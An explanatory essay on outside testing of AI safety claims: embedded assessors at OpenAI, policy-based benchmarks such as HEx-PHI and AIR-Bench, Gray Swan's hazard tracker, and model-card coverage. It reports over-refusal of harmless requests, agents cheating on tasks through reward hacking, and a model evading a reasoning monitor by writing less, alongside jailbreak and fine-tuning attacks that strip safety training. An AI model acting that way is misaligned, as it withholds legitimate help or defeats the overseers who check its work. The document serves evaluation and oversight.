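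An audit can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. The findings also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна notes in its summary of the post. OpenAI argues that the three methods together are more convincing than any one of them. That is true if their weaknesses differ, but evaluation awareness affects at least two of the three. OpenAI's staff also direct all three, so an assumption the staff share could skew the results of every method.

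### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders with enough access could check such assumptions. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September 2026 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first phase:

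| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably a second study of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

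The work could be valuable. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to the scores in this section, because Transluce will examine the tests that produce them. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms, including the limits. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can read models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests, and they can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings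 will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot beyond the cost of computing and workspace.

Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the agreements are welcome but fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors are at OpenAI only briefly, can't read the company's Slack messages, and may talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, thinks METR's assignment is extremely narrow, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Calvin still calls the projects reasonable if they are a first step.

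Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and he says nobody had a good answer. The three may not be impartial after losing their jobs, but Transluce supports their main point by saying that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

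OpenAI's announcement answers some of this, though it doesn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI promises "deep access" to models, source code, training data and staff, and describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It also ties them to the White House accord, which requires independent assessment but doesn't require that assessors get the same access as an employee. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer study in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce has promised to publish, before that study, what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

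## Tests built by outside researchers

Few outsiders will get the access that Apollo Research or METR has at OpenAI, but anyone can read a usage policy and send prompts to a public model. Since 2023, academics and companies have built tests they can run on every developer's models, often starting from the developers' published rules.

### From clauses to categories

HEx-PHI, an early example, came out of research on fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) investigated whether customers could remove a model's safety training this way. They needed forbidden requests on many subjects, so they sorted most of the uses prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies into categories and assembled 30 requests for each category.

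OpenAI's and Meta's policies mostly covered the same subjects, such as malware, fraud and child exploitation. Only OpenAI's had rules on political campaigning and on economic harms such as gambling, but the researchers kept those categories in HEx-PHI and used them to test both OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2.

Many of the test's requests came from attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Those attacks were conversations of several turns, and Qi and colleagues edited them so that a compliant model would produce the harmful material in its first reply. This makes the test easier to repeat but removes the gradual approach that a real attacker might take. GPT-3.5 Turbo fully carried out 1.8% of the requests at first, and 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

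Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* to compare methods of attack. They based its ten categories of misuse on OpenAI's policy and chose ten goals for each, such as writing a phishing email. The test specifies only the goal, so an attacker can use any prompt to reach it.

Each goal also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The counterpart to a business plan for a fake charity is a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests.

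Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew on far more documents for *AIR-Bench 2024*. They started from a list of risks in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which combines the policies of nine companies with government rules from the EU, the US and China. They grouped these risks into 45 broader categories and found that HEx-PHI covered only 23. One of the gaps was automated decision-making, which appears in the rules of all three governments.

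| Test | Rules it draws on | Categories | Test items | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies | 11 | 330 requests | GPT-4 reads the developer's policy and scores harm from 1 to 5 |
| JailbreakBench | OpenAI's usage policies | 10 | 100 forbidden goals and 100 harmless requests | Llama-3-70B marks each reply safe or unsafe |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 16 company policies and 8 government rules | 314 | 5,694 requests | GPT-4o follows instructions written for each category and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 |

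### How a rule loses its context

In 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both covered using models to make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. AIR-Bench groups such rules under automated decision-making, with a narrower category for credit. A language model then drafts a request, which at first may simply tell the model being tested to determine a client's eligibility from their credit score and income.

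Human editors and language models refine the draft over several rounds. In Zeng and colleagues' example, the finished prompt addresses the model as a bank's assistant and describes an applicant with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 who wants to borrow $50,000. GPT-4o also writes versions in unusual dialects and versions with claims of expert backing.

The finished prompt is much more realistic than the first draft, but all the added detail is about the applicant. It doesn't show whether a loan officer will review the answer or whether the applicant can appeal. Whether a bank complies with the rule might depend on these facts, but a model that decides on the loan fails the test either way.

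OpenAI's 2023 policy prohibited tailored financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. The corresponding category in HEx-PHI, "Tailored Financial Advice", omits that condition. Suppose a 58-year-old in a test item asks how to invest a redundancy payment. The policy allows the model to help if an adviser will check the reply before the client sees it, but not if the reply goes directly to the client. The prompt could be identical in both cases, so neither the model nor the judge can determine which applies.

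AIR-Bench is stricter still, because its judge gives no points for medical, legal or financial advice, even if the reply also tells the user to consult a professional. The Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests in this category, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a gap between Anthropic's policy and its models. They acknowledge that the benchmark tests the model alone, while a real product may include human oversight. The low score is therefore weak evidence that anyone was breaking Anthropic's rules.

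This part of AIR-Bench would be an even worse guide to models in 2026. OpenAI's HealthBench rewards useful answers to medical questions, so a model that did well on it would probably do badly here. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism: AIR-Bench tests models in isolation with single exchanges, although safety also depends on the users and the product around the model. Those factors matter less for ransomware, which a model should refuse to write in almost any setting.

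HEx-PHI omits some context-dependent rules, including those on legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions. Qi and colleagues excluded these because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests. This was sensible in a study of fine-tuning, since further training can't remove refusals that a model never made. But anyone who uses HEx-PHI to check compliance with OpenAI's 2023 policy will overestimate it, because the test leaves out several of the rules that the models were least likely to follow.

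### Judging the answers

A simple way to judge replies is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as harmful, but this can mislabel harmless replies. Qi and colleagues asked a model for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and it wrote one that concluded there was no good evidence for a link. The phrase search flagged the article as harmful, while GPT-4, which was also shown the policy and the request, gave it the best possible score.

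Ordinary content filters can miss harmful replies. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, GPT-4 gave 91.8% of its replies the worst score for harmfulness, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3%. Such filters look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can overlook politely worded instructions for a scam.

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges on 300 replies that human experts had labelled. The phrase search matched the experts' labels 56% of the time, GPT-4 90.3% and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. They chose Llama partly because anyone can download it and keep using the same version, whereas OpenAI can change GPT-4. But Llama wrongly marked 11.6% of the acceptable replies as unsafe, so a difference of a few percentage points between two attacks may come from the judge's errors.

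On AIR-Bench, GPT-4o and human graders agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human graders were five of the researchers, and they followed the same scoring rules as GPT-4o. The agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rules reliably, but not that the rules are right about, for example, financial advice.

In 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of AIR-Bench's requests and Databricks' DBRX Instruct refused 15%, while the strongest attack in JailbreakBench succeeded against GPT-4 for 78% of the goals. These scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models several times. Developers have also had more than two years to train on the published prompts, so a high score from a new model would be hard to interpret.

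### Tests that start elsewhere

MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, based its safety benchmark on its own list of hazards. *AILuminate* (2025) introduces the first full version, which covers 12 hazards, from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and specialised advice. Most of these resemble hazards in the companies' policies. That may be because people broadly agree on what is harmful, but the contributors also included staff from Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind, alongside academics and people from other organisations.

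*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the makers of a 2024 trial version of MLCommons's test identified problems in it that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate, and many more problems emerged in the following months.

An exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 judged a model by a very different standard, its stated purpose. The organisers combined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with Ai2's safety filter, WildGuard, and invited attendees to find flaws. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers told a packed room the hackers would fail. Over the next two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports.

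McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explain in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that the organisers first had to change the model card. Cards for language models gave safety scores but usually didn't state what the model was for, so by this definition no behaviour could count as a flaw. Ai2 and the Digital Safety Research Institute, where McGregor worked, added the intended uses to the card because the test required them.

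Buyers can use this standard to answer questions they might have, such as whether WildGuard could replace human moderators of English-language social media posts in South Africa, an example from McGregor and colleagues. A good score on a general toxicity test doesn't settle that, but testers can check a specific statement in the card that the model is or isn't suitable for this use.

It also suits systems that fail at random. A model that refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw toxic replies can still produce billions of such replies, and filing a separate security report for each would be useless if they all had the same cause. Sometimes the right response to a flaw is to correct the card without changing the model.

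However, a developer can avoid flaws by claiming very little. A model card that recommends a model only for summarising English news articles gives testers almost nothing to report, even though people will use the model for many other tasks. Still, a narrow claim that holds up is more useful to a buyer than a broad, untested one.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Buyers can't learn much about the models on sale in late 2026 from the tests of 2023 and 2024. The best independent comparison of those newer models is probably Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December. It covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, though few models have results for every benchmark. Subjects include chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control, security, privacy and bias.

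The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Gray Swan has held 19 of them since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% worked. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the successful attacks came from a fairly small and skilled group. This is useful in a test of safeguards because criminals can copy a skilled attacker's methods.

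The table combines results from the tracker, the news site iAfrica, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lower figures are better.

| Test | What the figure measures | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons safeguards | Chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological weapons safeguards | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
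| Prompt injection | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks works | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Cheating on tasks | Share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

The misuse figures are lower than the worst prompt-injection scores, but they cover only one attempt by the attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon would rise from 5.7% to about 59% over 15 attempts. iAfrica reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

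Cheating, also known as reward hacking, doesn't require an attacker. The agent gets an ordinary task and exploits a loophole to score well without really completing it. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to dismiss as noise, so a buyer's choice of model can matter a lot. But the results don't support a simple ranking of companies, because Google made both the model with the best prompt-injection score and the one that cheated in more than 60% of runs.

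Models that anyone can download were generally easier to manipulate. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and co-founder, argues that businesses that run such a model themselves need to know how well it behaves by default.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This probably keeps its scores meaningful for longer than AIR-Bench's, but outsiders can't check whether a prompt was fair or a grade was correct, so readers have to rely more on Gray Swan's judgement and independence.

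According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does business with the companies it ranks. In *Research-First AI Security*, Gray Swan advertises testing and protection for AI developers and the businesses that use their models. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited its tests in their system cards, so the tracker and the cards aren't fully independent evidence.

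Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, and it also makes Nemotron, one of the models tested. Nemotron came last on prompt injection, so Nvidia's involvement evidently didn't prevent a bad result. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee, which is relevant because an OpenAI model has the lowest cheating rate. These ties don't show that the scores are biased, but they do mean that "independent" here describes who runs the tests and publishes the results, not a company without financial ties to the developers.

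### Whose idea of harm?

A test that takes its categories from company policies can miss harms that companies would rather not discuss. Zeng and colleagues compared the documents behind AIR-Bench and found that the US government's 2023 executive order on AI covered the displacement and disempowerment of workers, while none of the 16 company policies did. Only one policy specifically covered non-consensual nudity.

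Independent definitions don't fully solve this problem. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a test with 1,000 prompts written by professional red teamers, and says that the test favours no company's view of safety. But the prompts cover requests that model providers would mostly agree a model should guard against. This makes the comparison between companies fair, but leaves out the harms on which they disagree.

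AIR-Bench broadened the list by adding government rules, but governments have interests too. One of its categories, disrupting social order, came only from Chinese regulations. AIR-Bench counts refusals in this category as safe, but many people elsewhere would want a model to help with some activities that a government might call disruptive. Zeng and colleagues also report the results for each set of rules separately, which is better than relying on the overall average.

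When outside researchers test a model against its developer's own policy, the developer can hardly call the standard unfair. The researchers can also show that the model does what its developer prohibits without first settling what counts as harm. Tested this way, the Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of the categories that Anthropic's policy covered, and OpenAI's models did less well against OpenAI's policy.

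This argument is good, but it applies better to some documents than to others. Usage policies mostly govern customers, but HEx-PHI turns them into rules for the model by telling the judge that models "should refuse to execute instructions" in the prohibited areas. In its clause on legal advice, OpenAI told users not to rely on a model as their only source, so a model that answered a legal question did not violate the clause. Behaviour specifications are a fairer basis for such tests because they describe how the model itself should behave.

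A developer can also improve its score against its own policy by deleting a rule. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit category of military and warfare from its usage policy. Zeng and colleagues link this change to the behaviour of two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused fewer than 10% of requests on the subject. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, so the published change can't explain its behaviour, though OpenAI may already have been planning the change. Refusals also fell across the policy's categories as a whole, from an average of over 60% in the older versions to under 40% in the newest.

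## Which published risks are tested and reported

A developer can gradually stop reporting tests for a risk while keeping its rule against it. This is harder to notice than a deleted rule, which anyone can find by comparing the old policy with the new one. OpenAI's system cards are a good place to look for such changes. In March 2023 the company listed twelve risks it had explored in GPT-4, and in September 2026 it published a much longer card for GPT-6 Astra.

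### From GPT-4's list to GPT-6 Astra's card

The table matches each of the twelve risks with the nearest heading or test in the Astra card. "None" means the risk has no heading in the card's first eight sections, which mainly cover the model's behavior.

| Risk in GPT-4's card (2023) | Nearest heading or test in Astra's card (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Hallucinations | Kept, with new tests |
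| Harmful content | Safe completions | Renamed, with many more tests |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | None | Less prominent |
| Disinformation and influence operations | None | Less prominent |
| Proliferation of weapons | Biological and chemical capability | Narrowed, with many more tests |
| Privacy | Data leaks by agents | Different subject |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity capability | Kept, with many more tests |
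| Risky emergent behaviours | Alignment | Renamed, with many more tests |
| Interactions with other systems | Prompt injection and agents' use of tools | Renamed, with many more tests |
| Economic impacts | None | Less prominent |
| Acceleration | None | Less prominent |
| Overreliance | Emotional reliance | Narrowed |

The risks that gained the most tests are mostly ones where a tester can recognise a failure, such as a working exploit or an email the agent shouldn't have sent, from a single record of what the model did. Testers can rarely recognise bias or economic harm from one record.

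Weapons testing has become deeper but now covers fewer kinds of weapon. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They asked the model and ordinary search engines the same questions, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy. They couldn't get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. This is the clearest case of a developer dropping a risk, and OpenAI publicly explained why.

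In 2023 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from using its models to offer health advice, so testers would have counted such advice as a violation. OpenAI now tries to improve the health advice its models give, and measures how well they give it. The Astra card reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 4.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Astra card also has a section on monitorability, a risk that wasn't on the 2023 list. Newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI relies partly on reading it to catch misbehaviour. The company tests monitors that are given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. OpenAI found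 no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without much reasoning. GPT-4 didn't reason at length before answering, so in 2023 there was no comparable reasoning to monitor.

OpenAI may still be working on risks that are less prominent in its system cards. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists other places where the company reports on safety, including academic papers, an online hub of test results, and reports on enforcement and on the attackers it has detected. OpenAI also publishes specialised cards, such as the one for ChatGPT Images 2.6, listed on its deployment safety page. That card covers image provenance (information about where a picture came from), which is relevant to disinformation. In 2024, the red teamers for OpenAI's GPT-4o still had bias and misinformation among their categories.

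The evidence is spread over so many documents that a reader who finds no heading for a risk in one of them can't easily tell whether OpenAI tested for it and reported the results elsewhere, tested for it but didn't report the results, or didn't test for it.

### Bias

Red teaming is poorly suited to finding bias because there is often no attacker and no single bad answer. Suppose a model screens job applications and recommends 50% of applicants from one group and 47% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each recommendation might look reasonable by itself. To distinguish a gap of that size from chance, a tester would need separate random samples of more than 2,000 applications from each group.

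GPT-4's testers mostly collected examples. Some versions of the model hedged when OpenAI's red teamers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. When a tester asked an early version who was getting married, it wrote sample sentences about couples such as "Lisa and Mark", each with a man's and a woman's name. The version OpenAI released answered that it couldn't provide information about individuals, which avoided the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman but left the question unanswered.

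OpenAI recognized that refusals can make bias worse, for example when a model declines to write insults about one group but writes them about another. The company also acknowledged that its tests had concentrated on stereotypes. It left much of the most consequential testing to customers, saying that anyone who used GPT-4 to help allocate jobs or other opportunities would need to check its performance across groups.

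At least at Anthropic, political bias is now the best-measured kind of bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on the company's paired-prompt test of even-handedness. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so others can repeat the test. But the test doesn't measure other kinds of bias, so a model could treat both parties' arguments fairly and still treat job applicants unfairly.

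### Privacy

In 2023 the privacy concern was mainly what a model could infer. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could connect a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code, and explain how. Combined with outside data, such reasoning might help someone identify a private individual. OpenAI responded by removing personal information from the training data where it could, training the model to reject requests to identify people, and building automated tests for those requests.

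The filtering continues, but in Astra's office tasks OpenAI measures a different kind of privacy failure, in which the agent already has access to private data and sends it to the wrong place. This is a sensible test for a model that reads people's email, but it doesn't cover a user who wants to track down a former partner. In that case, the model would fail by doing what the user asked.

People try to misuse models for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and surveillance is one of its seven areas of harm. Reports like this can show testers what kinds of requests to try, though they include only the misuse the developer detected.

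### Elections

Election interference suits adversarial testing better, because people trying to deceive voters will adapt if the model refuses. OpenAI's red teamers concluded that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. GPT-4 suggested plausible ways to set two factions against each other. When testers asked in several languages for text that favoured autocratic governments, it responded to even subtle hints about what they wanted. OpenAI reported these findings without a score, so nobody could use them to tell whether the next model was safer.

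Anthropic now publishes scores for how well Claude follows its election rules. Its Usage Policy bans deceptive political campaigns, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. Anthropic tests Claude with 600 prompts modelled on how people talk to it about elections. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The appropriate response is to decline the harmful prompts and help with the legitimate ones. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one.

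This test was clearly developed to meet a stated need, and it penalises over-refusal as well as harm. But scores are close to the maximum, and even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model that fails on none of 300 harmful prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1% on prompts of that kind, and an influence operation might send thousands of them.

The scores were lower when Anthropic simulated an influence operation over several turns, following the steps a real one might take. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic says that monitoring and the instructions in its own app, which the scores don't account for, reduce the risk further.

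Before it launched Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the only models to complete more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Its post gives no exact figures for either result, so outsiders can't use the results to track how quickly this ability is growing.

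Voters can also get wrong information from a model that nobody is attacking. Claude's training data has a cut-off date, so it may not include the current candidates. Anthropic therefore wrote more than 200 questions about the US midterms, each in three versions, and checked whether Claude searched the web before answering. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The test measures whether Claude searched, which is easier to check than whether its answer was right.

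OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes another way to give voters current information. In an update on 20 October, the company said that ChatGPT now uses data about registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a non-partisan organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. Claude's election banner sends US voters to a service from the same organisation. Using this outside source is probably better than relying on what either model learned in training, but an error in its data could reach users of both.

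Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans as notably similar. Google's elections page also mentions generative AI several times, but no other major platform had made a public statement about generative AI and that year's elections when the article appeared. A large part of the industry therefore had no published plan for testers to check.

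### Economic effects and competition

Red teaming can't show whether a model will put people out of work, because that depends on what employers do with it, how much it costs and whether demand for the work grows. The experts who examined GPT-4 for OpenAI included economists. More recent tests measure only how well models do specific tasks. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. A high score is evidence that a model can do parts of a job, but an employer might respond by hiring fewer people, asking the same people to do more, or changing nothing.

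Red teamers also have no prohibited use to test against, because none of the company policies behind AIR-Bench covered the displacement of workers. Such a rule would be strange, since customers often buy these products to save labour. Surveys and employment statistics suit this risk better than red teaming, but they can only measure the effects after release.

"Acceleration", another of GPT-4's twelve risks, was the risk that releasing a model could speed up the race between developers and weaken their safety standards. It is separate from AI self-improvement, which OpenAI now tracks and which concerns what a model can do. Acceleration depends on how companies behave, so evidence for it is more likely to be in their policies than in their test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measure their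 models' risk relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

### What safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

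To see how much of the shortfall developers could fix now, they also took the best score any company had received on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
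| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Even so, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The most serious weakness for red teaming is in the search for unknown risks. Most companies scored near zero on committing to this search because their frameworks concentrate on categories they have already defined, such as cyberattacks. Because red teamers were free to explore, they discovered that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. A test plan drawn only from a list of catastrophic risks would have given them little of that freedom.

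Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, which makes test results hard to act on. If a red team reports that 3% of attacks succeed, such a framework gives no way to tell whether 3% is too many.

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed written commitments, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. They also had to use judgement, and their standard comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who is one of them, and others. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google revised its framework in 2026, so the ranking may have changed. The finding that risk tolerances were missing is more likely to last, because it applied to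 every company.

### What model cards contain

System cards are supposed to report what happened after a developer made these promises, but many cards from outside the largest companies contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face and recorded whether each of 11 subjects was absent, mentioned or covered in detail. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, its performance scores and the computing it required. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Developers used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so finding the same facts in two cards can take some work.

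Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated system to score the public documentation of 50 models. The system searches the web for information on each subject, and three language models rate how complete it is by majority vote. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3. The highest-scoring developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, while most scored below 60%.

Deceptive behaviour was the worst-documented subject. Each of the 50 models could earn four points for it, and together they lost 148 of the possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

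Overall scores from this system need more caution. Mamirov and colleagues describe a scheme with 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36, so it isn't clear exactly what the models were scored on. Red teaming results count for 1% of the total in that table, so a card that omitted them could still score 99%. The system also rewards disclosure regardless of the results, so a detailed account of a bad child-safety record would outscore a brief account of a good one. Three language models may also make the same mistakes, which a majority vote wouldn't correct.

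Models that anyone can download usually come with a model card too, but often without rules for their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What accompanied the model | Number out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
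| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues searched the documentation for words associated with different risks and found terms about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256, and about harmful bias for 183. This method can't distinguish a test from a passing mention. Many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", which are of little use to someone building a product on the model. These sections didn't say how the developer had tested the model or what kind of attack had defeated its safeguards.

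A model's popularity had almost no bearing on how well its developer documented it. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google including more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. A few companies made many of the 500 models (Qwen models alone make up 19.2%), so the percentages also reflect those companies' habits and don't represent 500 independent developers.

Even a good usage policy may have little legal force. About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, which typically grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences leave almost no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a user might never learn of it. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, a standard usage policy and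 a licence written for such models, so that the three no longer contradict one another.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and xAI

Among these four companies, xAI's publications are the most like those of the largest US developers. Mamirov and colleagues describe its card for Grok 4.1 as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. They found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests and that Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting, including studies of the model's internal workings. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lacked much of what he gets from Anthropic's.

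By the end of 2025 xAI also had a safety framework. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral were not among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed.

According to Chae and colleagues, the licence for DeepSeek's full-size models has an attachment that restricts certain uses. Its distilled models, smaller ones trained on a larger model's output, come with a permissive MIT licence and the terms of whatever model DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek also assessed the safety of its R1 model in material accompanying a 2025 article in Nature, and rated the model's own safety as moderate. Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Mistral each documented some models sparsely and others more fully, so neither company seems to have followed a consistent standard.

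Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The modification requires very large commercial products to display the model's name but places no limits on harmful uses. A tester can still check whether the model helps with malware, but would need to take the standard for judging the results from another source.

This matters more for a downloadable model than for a closed one, because retraining can remove a downloaded model's refusals. Tests of its capabilities without safeguards are therefore especially relevant. For their closed models, the largest US developers report these tests in more detail than any others.

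### The charge of security theatre

A long card can still give false comfort. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in the version of the system tested, the testers and their resources, and the decisions that followed. They accepted that companies might use red teaming well in private, but argued that presenting it to the public as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of protection that does little to make anyone safer.

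In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it was working towards clearer terms for different kinds of testing, partly to avoid "false assurances". It still used "red team" for all of them in that card for simplicity.

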